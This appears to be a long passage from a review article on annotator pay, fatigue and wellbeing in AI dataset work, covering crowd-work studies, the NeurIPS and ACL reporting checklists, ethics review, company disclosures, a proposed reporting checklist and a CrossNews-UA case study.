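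The choice of workers can change the labels. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, asked 109 Mechanical Turk workers to identify misogynistic tweets. Workers' political leanings and sexist attitudes affected how often they labelled a tweet as hate speech and how often they agreed with experts. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that wages influence who is willing to do such work. A raise could therefore change the labels by attracting different people, even if nobody became more careful, but the experiment did not compare rates of pay.

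Pay can also keep people on a job. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes research in which a bonus for reaching a milestone was the best way to keep workers through a long series of tasks. In another study, pay affected whether people abandoned a task but not whether they returned for a second round.

Experienced annotators can be worth keeping. In a later round of Jain and colleagues' study, after people in the pool had gained practice, annotators without AI help scored 74.1 percent on the difficult sentences, nearly seven points higher than in the earlier round. That gain was larger than the one the bonus produced, though different people may have taken part in the two rounds.

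### What Mechanical Turk workers said

Huang, Fleisig and Klein surveyed American MTurk workers for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) and kept 148 of 207 responses after removing spam and incomplete answers. Seventy-three percent said a bonus would make them try harder, and 49 percent said the same of higher regular pay. Several trusted bonuses only from requesters with a good reputation. One worker explained that regular pay came within 30 days, but requesters could take as long as they liked to pay a bonus.

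Respondents preferred reliable, reasonable pay to very high pay that they might not receive. The median minimum rate they would accept for a task was $12 an hour. One said that extremely high rates made people rush to finish as many items as possible before others took them. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend paying about $15 an hour and not much more.

This advice is based on workers' opinions rather than an experiment. The rush also comes partly from letting all annotators compete for the same batch. A requester who reserved a fixed number of items for each annotator could pay more without making them rush.

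Workers objected strongly to unexplained rejections, and 22 percent said a requester had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. Minimum response times didn't necessarily make workers more careful, since 42 percent spent the extra time on other things. Time on the page may therefore overstate how much effort a worker put in.

### Piece rates and pasted answers

A piece rate rewards any shortcut that the requester doesn't notice. Suppose an annotator earns $2 for a written answer that takes ten minutes, which works out to $12 an hour. Pasting in a chatbot's answer takes two minutes and brings in $60 an hour. If the requester raises the price to $3, writing the answer pays $18 an hour and pasting one in pays $90.

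At either price, the annotator earns more by pasting answers unless the requester catches more than four out of five of them. The threat of losing future work makes pasting less attractive, especially when the work pays well. A higher piece rate can therefore discourage cheating, but only if cheats have a real chance of being caught.

Hourly pay removes the reward for finishing sooner. It doesn't remove the temptation to save effort, and a daily target makes speed valuable again.

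An early study by Veselovsky and colleagues in 2023 found that up to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI models. Huang and colleagues report that the task was to summarise text, which is easy to hand over to a chatbot, so the figure shouldn't be applied to all tasks on the platform.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem continues on other platforms. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) cite research from 2025 in which 34 percent of Prolific participants said they had used language models for open-ended questions. They also surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had noticed answers produced by language models. The share was 60 percent among those with more than five years' experience.

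These are shares of researchers, so they don't show how many answers came from models. Some researchers may have missed such answers, and others may have mistaken human writing for a model's. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

The 44 researchers most often reported an AI-like style and unusually fast work as signs that an annotator had used a model. Seventeen rejected submissions that they thought came from a model, but there is no reliable way to tell. Suppose 340 of 1,000 annotators paste answers from a model, and a detector catches 80 percent of them but also flags 10 percent of honest annotators. It would flag 272 people correctly and 66 wrongly, so about one rejection in five would be a mistake.

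Pasting a model's answers also undermines majority votes. If several annotators ask the same model whether a post is toxic, the requester pays for several human judgements but gets one model's judgement several times.

### Experiments with short breaks

Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013), in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, tested breaks on 270 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers rated Wikipedia articles, decided whether to merge database entries, or identified the subjects of images. Each job offered at least an hour of work. One group worked without breaks, another sometimes got a comic to read, and a third got a game where they could gamble some of their earnings. Total pay was the same with and without breaks.

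The paper doesn't give the length of the breaks, but it cites earlier research, including a study of data entry, in which breaks of 3 to 30 seconds could help. Longer breaks generally helped more.

The effect on how much work people did depended on the task. The published estimates imply the following differences from the group without breaks:

| Task | Comic | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | About 4.6 times as much work | About 3 times as much |
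| Merging database entries | About 2.8 times as much | No clear difference |
| Identifying images | No clear difference | Less than half as much |

Accuracy and speed improved slightly with breaks, but not by enough to rule out chance. Rzeszotarski and colleagues suggest that breaks interrupted the quick, easy image task more than they refreshed people. With only 30 people per group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

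Breaks can also improve each person's accuracy without raising the average, if they keep tired workers who would otherwise have left. Working longer isn't necessarily good for the worker. If a break to read a comic keeps someone labelling for another hour, they may end up more tired than if they had stopped.

Requesters can learn little from the experiment about paid breaks during a shift spent ranking chatbot answers. To test such breaks, a vendor would have to pay annotators for the time and lower their targets to match.

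### Assigning work by mood and fatigue

Another approach is to give each item to someone who is likely to be alert. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025), a master's dissertation from the University of Coimbra, describes a program that ranks annotators by their past accuracy, mood and fatigue. The program is designed for active learning, which reduces labelling costs by collecting labels only for the items expected to improve the model most.

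In simulations, the program led to fewer labelling errors than a method that ignored mood and fatigue. Mortágua programmed fatigue to lower the simulated annotators' performance by 2 percent in one set of tests and 4 percent in another. The results show that the program can use information about fatigue when fatigue causes errors, but not that it would help real annotators. The test data were also tables and images, such as wine measurements and handwritten digits, rather than text.

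With real people, a requester would have to estimate mood and fatigue by questioning or monitoring them. Contractors would have a reason to hide their tiredness if admitting it meant fewer tasks. A program that withheld work from tired annotators might improve the labels but reduce the income of those who most needed it. Paying annotators for their breaks would avoid that conflict.

### The moral argument and the quality argument

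Laux and colleagues argue that AI developers have an economic incentive to improve annotators' conditions. This argument may persuade a manager who would ignore an appeal to fairness, but it justifies only those improvements that make labels better by enough to be worth the cost.

A paid break could improve accuracy but reduce the number of correct labels. Suppose an annotator labels 100 posts an hour with 90 percent accuracy, producing 90 correct labels. A five-minute break each hour leaves time for about 92 posts at the same pace. Even if accuracy rises to 93 percent, the requester gets only about 85 correct labels an hour. A requester who cared only about the number of correct labels would cancel the break.

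Ho and colleagues' proofreaders found fewer mistakes when they were sure of being paid, and Herbst's typists produced less on an hourly wage. If only output mattered, these results would give requesters a reason to keep annotators' income uncertain. Requesters would also have no reason to improve conditions in tasks such as transcription, where extra pay seems to make little difference.

The moral argument for better pay and breaks doesn't depend on whether they improve labels, because requesters and vendors set the price and the pace, while annotators bear the effects on their time and health. *In Crowd Veritas* cites a study that found no effect of pay on performance but still stressed the need to pay crowd workers ethically, because they have little bargaining power. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022), which describes software for running annotation tasks, lists conflicting studies on pay and quality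 but calls for at least $15 an hour.

Requesters may buy fewer labels if minimum pay is very high. This is a serious objection to setting it that high, but it doesn't justify hiding unpaid time or making people work without rest. Once annotators have decent pay and time to recover, a requester can run experiments on label quality to decide whether to spend the remaining money on bonuses, clearer rules or better tools.

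## What dataset papers are asked to report and do report

Readers of a dataset paper can judge how its annotators were treated only if the authors describe it. The pressure to do so comes mainly from conferences, which make authors answer a checklist when they submit a paper.

### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced its paper checklist in 2021. For studies that use crowd workers or other human subjects, it asks whether the paper includes the full instructions and details of any compensation. It also asks about risks to participants, which would include distressing text, and about approval by an institutional review board, the American term for a research ethics board. The checklist has no question about working hours or breaks.

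The 2021 version asked specifically for the estimated hourly wage and the total spent on participants, according to *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023). Authors can now answer with a price per task, which doesn't reveal hourly pay.

NeurIPS also has a minimum-wage rule, but words it in three ways. The Code of Ethics in the NeurIPS handbook (2026) refers to the minimum hourly rate "in the region where the work is carried out". The online checklist guidelines refer to the minimum wage "in your country". The form that authors fill in refers to "the country of the data collector", which could mean the researcher or the annotator. An American university that hired annotators in Nairobi would owe them $7.25 an hour under the second wording but about $0.71 under the first, assuming the general labourer's minimum and a 45-hour week. None of the three specifies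 whether unpaid time counts.

NeurIPS rejects papers that lack a checklist, but authors may answer "no" if they give a reason. The online guidelines also allow "NA" when information is not available, so authors who don't know what a vendor paid its annotators could choose it. Reviewers see the answers, and NeurIPS publishes them with accepted papers. In its reviewing guidelines for the dataset track, NeurIPS (2026) invites reviewers to use the checklist as a tool. In 2024 the conference also tested an AI checklist assistant, described in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024), but only authors saw its results.

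None of these steps involves looking at payment records. NeurIPS can investigate a suspected breach of its Code of Ethics even after publication, revoke the paper's published status and inform the authors' institutions. It would probably investigate only after a complaint.

Even a clear answer may not show whether authors followed the wage rule. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which tests language models' advice, answers "yes" and reports paying two raters from Prolific £9 an hour. The British minimum wage for adults has been above £12 since April 2025, so £9 would be too low if the raters worked in Britain, but the answer doesn't give their country. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a set of questions about hospital records, answers "N/A" because the 11 medical experts who reviewed the data were unpaid co-authors.

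### The Responsible NLP checklist

The checklist of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, goes further on pay. ACL Rolling Review, the association's peer-review system, asks authors to report the payment per task, including bonuses, and to explain how they estimated the time a task would take, why the wage was fair, and whether it was adequate for where the participants live.

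Authors must also report any warnings they gave participants, such as warnings about offensive content, and whether an ethics board approved or exempted the study. The guidance on consent gives the example of telling crowd workers how researchers will use their data. Neither conference asks how many hours a day annotators worked, and the closest item is the estimate of task time.

Authors may answer "no" to a question on ACL Rolling Review's Responsible NLP Checklist if they give a reason, but ACL Rolling Review rejects papers that systematically leave out explanations. Misleading answers can also lead to rejection. *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (ACL Rolling Review, 2025) announced that the answers would be published with accepted papers, starting with that year's EMNLP conference. Annotators could in principle spot a false answer there, although those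 who work through a vendor may not know which dataset they labelled.

### Datasheets and CrowdWorkSheets

Researchers can also document a dataset with a voluntary questionnaire. The best known is Datasheets for Datasets, which Gebru and colleagues published in its final form in 2021. It includes questions about who collected the data, how they were paid, and whether the material might upset viewers. Its consent questions concern the people the data describe. Both conferences point authors to it, but neither requires it.

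CrowdWorkSheets, the framework by Díaz and colleagues, has more questions about annotators' relationship with the requester. It asks whether annotators knew the risks before they started, how they could contact the requester, and whether they can later withdraw their data. Díaz and colleagues describe long hours as a problem in crowd work but include no question about them.

| | NeurIPS checklist | Responsible NLP checklist | Datasheets for Datasets | CrowdWorkSheets |
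|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Details of compensation | Amount per task and why it is fair | How data collectors were paid | Amount and any pay standard used |
| Hours and breaks | No question | Estimated task time only | No question | No question |
| Distressing material | As a risk to participants | Warnings in the instructions | As a feature of the data | Risks, and whether annotators knew of them |
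| Annotators' consent | No separate question | Whether and how authors obtained it | No separate question | Knowledge of the data's release; right to withdraw |
| Ethics review | Approval, if applicable | Approval or exemption | Any review | No question |
| Compulsory | Yes, but "no" is allowed | Yes, but "no" is allowed | No | No |

### How many papers report pay

Before these checklists, few papers mentioned pay. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) searched 6,776 papers from three language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020 and found 703 that used crowd workers. Of these, 122 discussed payment and 14 mentioned ethics review. The payment count even included papers that only declared their wages ethical.

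Hawkins and Mittelstadt later examined papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, and compared them with psychology papers from the publisher Springer:

| Papers using crowd workers | Number | Report pay | Report ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-processing conferences, 2015–2020 | 703 | 17% | 2% |
| NeurIPS 2020, before the checklist | 34 | 12% | 18% |
| NeurIPS 2021, with the checklist | 48 | 54% | 19% |
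| ICLR 2020 | 23 | 13% | 9% |
| ICLR 2021, with a code of ethics | 40 | 13% | 3% |
| Psychology papers, 2021 | 268 | 65% | 72% |

The jump at NeurIPS is too large to be due to chance. ICLR introduced a code of ethics in 2021 that did not ask about pay, and reporting there did not change. A direct question seems to work better than a general code. But the NeurIPS checklist also asked directly about ethics review, and the share of papers that mentioned it barely changed. One likely reason is that authors had to report approval only "if applicable", and many may have thought it did not apply to their work.

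Part of the gap with psychology comes from differences in the kind of research. Nearly all the psychology papers studied the participants' own behaviour, while most of the NeurIPS papers used people to evaluate a model's output. Among the 22 NeurIPS papers that studied behaviour, 45 percent reported ethics review, compared with 73 percent of similar psychology papers.

The largest recent audit shows slower progress. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published at ACL venues between 2018 and 2025. From 2018–2021 to 2022–2025, the share of tasks with no information about pay fell from 62.5 to 36.7 percent, and the share with a specific pay rate rose from 18.1 to 31.8 percent.

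Authors became more likely to report paying annotators, but hardly more likely to say how much. Of the tasks reported as paid, 64 percent came with a specific rate in the earlier period and 66 percent in the later one. The rest had only a general statement, such as that payment was fair.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no clear jump in overall reporting when the Responsible NLP checklist arrived in 2022. Reporting was already improving, and then improved more slowly. This doesn't contradict the NeurIPS result, because their score combined up to 21 details, and pay was only one of them. Authors may also have changed their reporting habits a year earlier because of the NeurIPS checklist. True reporting rates are probably somewhat lower than these figures, since the researchers selected papers that mentioned human annotation or evaluation in the title or abstract.

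Studies that used people to evaluate a model reported less about their annotators than studies that created a dataset did. When a paper claims that a chatbot is good based on people's judgements of its answers, readers are therefore less likely to learn who those people were or what they were paid.

Reporting is similar for datasets with recorded speech. *TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) audited the documentation of 114 datasets that include human voices. Just over half of the crowdsourced ones mentioned compensation, and most of those reported only whether participants were paid.

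### Workload, breaks and wellbeing

The audits contain far less about the conditions that might tire annotators, partly because the auditors seldom looked for them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recorded 26 kinds of information about each task, and none concerned hours, breaks or wellbeing. The closest to these was the number of items each annotator labelled, which authors reported for 25.2 percent of tasks in 2022–2025. Readers can sometimes calculate an average from the totals, but an average doesn't show whether one person did most of the work.

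Hutiri and colleagues' framework has 143 indicators, including one for maximum daily hours. But they scored each dataset on broader categories, so they have no count of how many reported a limit.

Better reporting of quality control would also help readers judge the risk of fatigue. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) collected 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or validation. They rated quality management as good or excellent in most of the papers they assessed but subpar in 30 percent. They name tiredness as one cause of drift and recommend labelling in batches, with a check after each. The papers rarely mentioned this process, pilot studies or annotator training. The ratings were based only on what the papers reported, so some of the projects with poor ratings may have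 been well run.

Even papers on hate speech seldom discuss wellbeing. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a review of how researchers label hate speech, found only nine papers that discussed the wellbeing of annotators, participants or researchers, while 21 discussed anonymisation, which mainly protects the people who wrote the posts. Fourteen papers reported ethics approval or an exemption, and another 27 discussed ethics without stating whether a board had reviewed the work.

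Dataset papers rarely report whether annotators took breaks. *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (2025) is an exception. Its ethics statement reports that each annotator took a break every hour or whenever they felt unwell, but doesn't specify how long the breaks were or whether annotators were paid for them.

### Why ethics boards often leave annotators out

Ethics boards in the United States follow a federal regulation on human subjects research called the Final Rule. Nearly all American universities apply it regardless of who funds the research, but it generally doesn't cover research inside companies. According to Shmueli and colleagues, annotators count as human subjects if the researcher obtains information about them through interaction and uses it, or handles private information that could identify them.

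An annotator who marks the nouns in a sentence provides information about the sentence rather than about themselves, so an institutional review board (IRB) may decide that the project has no human subjects. Some researchers never ask a board to decide. Shmueli and colleagues quote the statement "paid labeling does not require IRB approval" from Carnegie Mellon University teaching material.

Labels are harder to separate from information about the worker when they express a judgement. Deciding whether a post is hateful may reveal a worker's politics, and writing a story may reveal their personality. Mechanical Turk also showed requesters how long each worker took, which is arguably information about the worker.

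*Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2022) distinguishes information about workers from information that only comes from them. It recommends against treating all crowd work as human-subjects research, but recommends that review boards examine related studies together to close a loophole. One team could collect labels to train a model, which needs no review, and publish the labels without the annotators' names. A second team could then use those labels to study the annotators' attitudes, also without review, because it never contacts or identifies anyone.

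This approach makes sense for deciding what counts as research on people, but it is a poor way to identify annotators at risk. Suppose two projects each give annotators 200 abusive passages a day. If the first only trains a classifier, a board may never review it. If the second also measures the annotators' distress or tiredness, it collects information about them and probably needs approval, so researchers who pay attention to their annotators' health face more paperwork than those who don't.

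The NeurIPS Code of Ethics partly avoids this problem because it applies to any direct interaction with human participants. Authors must follow their institution's review process or, if it has none, arrange an informal equivalent, for example with colleagues. The code may still not cover annotators who deal only with a vendor.

Some projects carry so little risk that skipping ethics review is reasonable. *MedFabric* (2026), a test of whether models can detect false medical statements, paid three annotators with biomedical training $50 an hour to work on published abstracts. The annotators consented on a call before starting. The paper states that nobody sought ethics review and explains why, so readers can judge the decision.

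### What AI companies disclose

AI companies usually describe a new model in a technical report or system card, which doesn't have to meet a conference's rules. Their published statements about annotators are mostly general commitments. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) states that the company works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe workplaces. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card (2023) promises annotators a market wage and the right to refuse unpleasant tasks. Google's first Gemini report (2023) promises at least a local living wage.

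Google's promise is the easiest to test, because independent organisations publish living-wage estimates for many places. But none of the three documents gives an hourly pay rate or a limit on hours, so outsiders can't check any of these commitments without evidence from vendors or annotators.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies on what they make public. Seven of the 100 indicators in its first edition, in 2023, concerned data labour, including wages, workers' locations and labour protections. The ten developers earned an average of 17 percent of the available points for data labour. The average score across all subjects rose to 58 out of 100 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025, when the researchers also revised the indicators.

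The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but the template that the European Commission issued for it in July 2025 has no question about what annotators earned or how long they worked. Providers must describe the sources of their data, such as public datasets, websites, users and other AI models, and they may have to mention data they bought from a vendor.

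## What a dataset paper should say about annotator welfare

Partnership on AI's *Transparency Template* (2024), which the industry-funded nonprofit released as a draft for public comment, comes closest to a full report on annotators' conditions. Project teams have to explain how they set pay, whether they counted the time annotators spend on training, instructions and finding tasks, and whether they paid for all completed work. Companies also report where workers live, how many are employees or contractors, and what help they get with traumatic content. The template has no question about working hours or breaks.

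The list below is a proposal, not an established standard. Most of its items on pay and wellbeing come from that template and from CrowdWorkSheets. The items on workload, breaks and label checks come from the research on fatigue. Readers need them to judge whether tiredness could have affected the labels. A project counts as large if anyone labels for more than ten hours in total or two hours in one session, though these limits are a matter of judgement.

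| Item | What authors report | Which projects |
|---|---|---|
| Pay rate | Amount per item or per hour, and any bonus | All |
| Time per item | Median and both quartiles, and how the authors measured it | All |
| Effective hourly pay | The median, and the amount that a quarter of annotators earned less than | All |
| Unpaid steps | Each step that earned nothing, and how long it took | All |
| Rejection | Share of items rejected, and how many of those still earned something | All |
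| Country and yardstick | Where annotators lived, and the minimum or living wage there, with its date | All |
| Workload | Median and highest number of items and hours per person | All |
| Distressing content | What kind, if any, and whether annotators knew before they accepted | All |
| Item order | The same for everyone, or shuffled for each annotator | All |
| Longest session | Longest stretch of work without a gap of 30 minutes | Large or distressing |
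| Breaks | Whether annotators could take them, earned money during them and took them | Large or distressing |
| Complaints | Where annotators could complain, how many did and what changed | Large or distressing |
| Deadlines | Timers, daily targets and the final date | Large |
| Timestamps | When annotators gave each label, in a form that protects them | Large |
| Hidden repeats | How many items came up twice, and how many labels changed in each direction | Large |
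| Change over a session | Labels and accuracy early and late in a session | Large |
| Right to skip | Whether skipping an item cost the annotator money | Distressing |
| Support | What help was available, how many used it and whether the time was paid | Distressing |

### Why readers need the pay items

A paper that reports a piece rate should also report the median and quartiles of the time per item. Readers can then use the median to estimate what a typical annotator earned per hour, and the upper quartile to estimate what slower annotators earned. The lower quartile can reveal rushing, for example if a quarter of the labels took five seconds or less on posts that take 15 seconds to read. Authors should also explain how they measured time, because a timer on the page keeps running while an annotator does something else.

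A platform's records may not include unpaid hours, so authors can ask annotators at the end of the job how long they spent on unpaid steps. If they then calculate each person's pay, readers can see whether some annotators earned much less, even when the average is decent.

Dataset papers often mention that labels were discarded, but not whether annotators were paid for them. CrowdWorkSheets, by Díaz and colleagues, includes an invented example in which annotators earn $6.25 for labeling 40 tweets, which takes up to 15 minutes, or $25 an hour. The example reports that 12 percent of the data was discarded for failing quality checks, but not whether annotators were paid for that work. If they weren't, average pay was $22 an hour. Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022) recommend paying for all completed work except in cases of obvious abuse or fraud.

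Readers can't choose a wage standard without knowing where annotators lived. In the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, authors gave a country of residence for only 14.7 percent of annotation tasks in 2022–2025.

### Why readers need the other items

Totals can hide a very uneven workload, so readers need the median and highest workload per person. A limit on hours is also useful, but it shows only how long annotators were allowed to work. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), which describes a dataset of contradictory peer reviews, reports a limit of six hours a day to reduce fatigue. Each pair of reviews took 30 to 40 minutes, so an annotator could finish 9 to 12 pairs a day. The paper's statement on pay doesn't mention how many hours annotators actually worked or whether they rested.

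Offering breaks does little for annotators who lose money by taking them, so a dataset paper needs to report whether breaks were paid and how many annotators took them. Gaps between annotation timestamps can help show who took breaks, but a gap may also mean that an annotator was waiting for work.

The topic of a dataset doesn't always show whether the work was distressing. Shmueli and colleagues cite a case in which some people annotating broadcast news for the Linguistic Data Consortium, an organisation that supplies language data, had nightmares about the task. The consortium arranged activities to relieve stress. A lack of complaints also needs context, because the annotators may have been content or may have had nowhere to complain.

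Readers need to know the order in which annotators labelled the items, because a majority vote doesn't correct mistakes caused by an order that all the annotators shared. A single agreement score can also hide a decline in agreement between batches. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, the overall kappa for the Setswana tweets was 0.76, which is usually considered excellent, but kappa had fallen to 0.60 by the last batch. The researchers recommend reporting agreement for each batch.

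One suggested check is an alert when the average run of identical labels exceeds 1.8, but the right threshold depends on the mix of labels. If 90 percent of posts are harmless and the posts appear in random order, correct labels produce an average run of about 5.6.

### The CrossNews-UA case

*CrossNews-UA* (Dementieva, Sukhodolskaya and Fraser, 2025) describes a dataset of 500 pairs of news articles. One article in each pair is in Ukrainian, and the other is in Ukrainian, Polish, Russian or English. For each pair, three annotators on the platform Toloka judged whether the articles matched on who, what, where and when, and explained their answer about what had happened.

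Annotators earned $0.26 for each accepted pair. The researchers aimed to pay Ukraine's minimum wage, then $1.12 an hour, and annotators reached it if they spent no more than about 14 minutes on a pair. Pairs took 9.06 minutes on average, so accepted work paid about $1.72 an hour.

| Item | What the paper gives | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Pay rate | $0.26 per accepted pair, $0.20 per accepted exam task, $0.15 for some rejected pairs | Nothing important |
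| Time per item | Mean of 9.06 minutes | Median, quartiles, method |
| Effective hourly pay | Enough for a rough estimate | Median, lower quartile |
| Unpaid steps | Training was unpaid | Length of training, time spent finding tasks |
| Rejection | Spending on partly paid rejections; fewer than 10 percent of rejections appealed | Number that earned nothing |
| Country and yardstick | Ukraine's minimum wage | Annotators' country, date of the minimum |
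| Workload | Median of 52 tasks per person, highest 138 | Hours, longest session, deadlines |
| Breaks | Nothing | All of it |
| Wellbeing | Removal of sensitive topics, appeals, high project ratings | Right to skip, support, number of complaints |
| Label checks | Three judgements per pair, agreement on each question | Order, timestamps, repeats, change over a session |

Rejection seems to have been common. The budget includes $250.04 for accepted pairs at a basic rate of 20 cents, and $129.95 for rejected pairs, for which workers were paid 15 cents because the written comments were valid. At those rates, about 1,250 pairs were accepted and 866 were rejected but partly paid, so about four in ten paid tasks were rejections. These counts are approximate because the budget lines add up to $483.47, not the stated $464.16, and the line for the 6-cent bonus implies about 1,320 accepted pairs.

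Counting the partly paid rejections lowers average pay to about $1.42 an hour, which is still above the $1.12 minimum. Pay would fall below the minimum only if there was more than one completely unpaid rejection for every four paid tasks, and the paper doesn't report how many rejections were unpaid.

Dementieva and colleagues take the low rate of appeals as a sign that their quality control worked. But winning an appeal against a partly paid rejection would presumably have earned an annotator 11 cents, so many may have thought appealing wasn't worth the time. A language model assessed the written comments, and the researchers report that it had a true positive rate of 96 percent and a false negative rate of 75 percent. Under the usual definitions these two rates must add up to 100 percent, so readers can't tell how often the model turned down good work.

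The unpaid training lowered hourly pay most for people who did few tasks. Someone who did the median of 52 tasks worked for just under eight hours and would have earned about $11 at the average rate. A little over two hours of unpaid training and searching would have brought that person's hourly pay down to the minimum wage. For someone who did ten tasks, 25 minutes would have been enough. Slow workers may also have earned less than the minimum, but without the quartiles readers can't tell how many did.

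The comparison with Ukraine's minimum wage makes sense only for annotators who lived there. The researchers selected people by language, and a Ukrainian speaker in Poland would have had a legal minimum several times higher. The comparison also depends on the date, because Ukraine's hourly minimum was 40.46 hryvnias before 2024, 42.6 from January 2024 and 48 from April, according to a document published by the Council of Europe. The $1.12 figure could be either of the first two rates, depending on the exchange rate. The minimum was 52 hryvnias by 2026, according to WageIndicator's *Minimum Wage* (2026).

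The busiest annotator submitted 138 tasks, which would take about 21 hours at the average speed. The paper doesn't show whether this work was spread over a month, which would be a light load, or done in a weekend, which would be a very heavy one. Readers can't judge whether tiredness affected the labels, because they don't know how long people worked at a stretch or whether their answers changed as they worked.

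The evidence on wellbeing is better. The researchers used a language model to remove pairs about sensitive topics, and annotators rated the main project 4.98 out of 5 for its pay, design and organisers. The paper doesn't report how many people left a rating, and those who failed the exam or gave up may not have left one. The instructions also told annotators to open the original articles, where they may have seen disturbing pictures or links that the filter had not checked.

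Readers can reasonably conclude that average pay for labelling was above the Ukrainian minimum. They can't conclude that every annotator reached the minimum.

### A model paragraph

The following paragraph describes an imaginary large project with distressing content. **All its figures are invented, including the living wage.**

> Forty annotators in Kenya marked forum posts as toxic or not toxic for $0.05 a post. The labelling page recorded a median time of 30 seconds a post (quartiles 23 and 40). Including half an hour of instructions and testing, which paid $2.50, median effective pay was $5.90 an hour, and a quarter of annotators earned less than $4.70. The local living wage was $4.20 an hour in January 2026. Time spent finding the job is unknown. The authors paid for every completed post, including the 2 percent they rejected. Annotators labelled a median of 900 posts in 7.5 hours, and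 at most 2,000 in 17 hours. The longest session was 2.8 hours. The task had no timer and a ten-day deadline. Annotators could take a ten-minute break every hour, which paid $1, and took 80 percent of these breaks. The job advertisement warned of slurs and threats. Annotators could skip a post and still earn the $0.05, and skipped 3 percent. Fewer than five used the free counselling, which paid the same hourly rate as breaks. Six complained to the authors, mostly about an unclear rule on quotations, which the authors rewrote. Each annotator saw the posts in a different random order, with 20 hidden repeats. Across the 800 repeats, 51 labels changed from toxic to not toxic and 45 changed the other way. Annotators marked 18.4 percent of posts toxic in the first half hour of a session and 18.1 percent in the last. Accuracy on posts with known answers was 91 percent in both. The dataset gives the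 minutes since the last break for each label.

With these figures, readers could check the pay calculation and compare it with a different wage standard. They could also calculate that the net change on the repeats was 0.75 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points, which rules out a large net shift but not a small one.

### If a vendor won't disclose wages

Many authors who buy labels from a vendor don't know what the annotators earned, and the vendor may treat wages as a trade secret. The best time to ask is before signing the contract. Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* (2024), also a draft, suggests asking how the vendor sets pay, whether it ever withholds wages, and how precisely it can state where workers live. It also says the contract could include wage obligations, and it has vendors submit monthly or quarterly reports on hours worked.

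A contract could include this clause: "Before the final payment, the vendor will give the client, for each country, the median and lower-quartile hourly pay and the median and longest weekly hours of annotators on this project. The client may publish these figures." The vendor could still supply false numbers, so a further clause could require it to show the published figures to the annotators, who would know whether they were plausible.

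A large AI company can insist on such terms more easily than a university group that spends $5,000. The International Organization for Standardization's management standard for AI gives the smaller buyer some support. Laux and colleagues note that it requires organisations to provide or demand documentation of the datasets they acquire, including details of labelling. The passage they quote doesn't mention wages, so a vendor could comply and still refuse to disclose them.

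Authors who can't get wage figures from their vendor can write "wages unknown; the vendor declined to provide them" and report the price they paid per label, which is not the same as the annotators' pay. OpenAI, for example, paid Sama $12.50 an hour for work that earned the annotators at most about $2 an hour.

### If timestamps could identify people

Published data can reveal who the annotators are, especially in small groups. The Setswana researchers published the time of every label by three students at one university. They replaced the names with letters, but a classmate who knew which students took part might still recognise one from their working hours. Platform IDs can be riskier to publish. Shmueli and colleagues explain that a web search for a Mechanical Turk worker's ID could lead to the worker's Amazon product reviews, and that one published paper had included such IDs in a figure.

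According to Huang and colleagues, requesters commonly drop annotators' IDs before analysing the data. Unless neutral codes replace the IDs, nobody can calculate hours per person or follow changes in one annotator's labels. *MedFabric*, for example, identifies its three annotators only as a, b and c. Authors can keep the list that links codes to people until the deadline for annotators to withdraw their data, then destroy it.

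Authors can also publish less precise times and check whether these still single anyone out. *WELD* (2025), a dataset on employees' emotions at work, groups its records by participant code, month, hour of day, and weekday or weekend, and reports at least eight records in every group. But records with the same participant code belong to the same person, so this doesn't show that eight people share a pattern. A better check would leave the code out of the grouping and count the people in each group.

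Rounding timestamps to the hour to protect annotators' privacy makes them useless for studying fatigue. For each label, authors can instead publish the minutes since the session began and since the last break, without the date or time of day. To show how much time passed between different annotators labelling the same item, they can use broad ranges such as "under an hour" and "more than a day". With only three or four annotators, even this may reveal too much about them, so it is safer to publish results for the whole group and keep the detailed records private.

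### If a small team lacks time

Small projects need only the first nine items, and most of the figures come from payment records and the labelling software. *When Reviews Disagree* covers the basis of pay, the daily limit and the time per item in six sentences. CrossNews-UA cost less than $500 to annotate, but its paper reports more about pay than most papers do.

Some projects can report even less. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that annotators worked for free on 15.3 percent of tasks in 2022–2025, including tasks that authors did themselves. When authors label their own data, "unpaid; the authors did the work" covers the pay items, but the paper should still report their hours because researchers also get tired.

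Finding the right wage standard takes time, particularly when annotators live in several countries. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists a spreadsheet template for recording local living wages and another for comparing vendors, both from Partnership on AI. A university department could fill in the wage template once a year for all its researchers.

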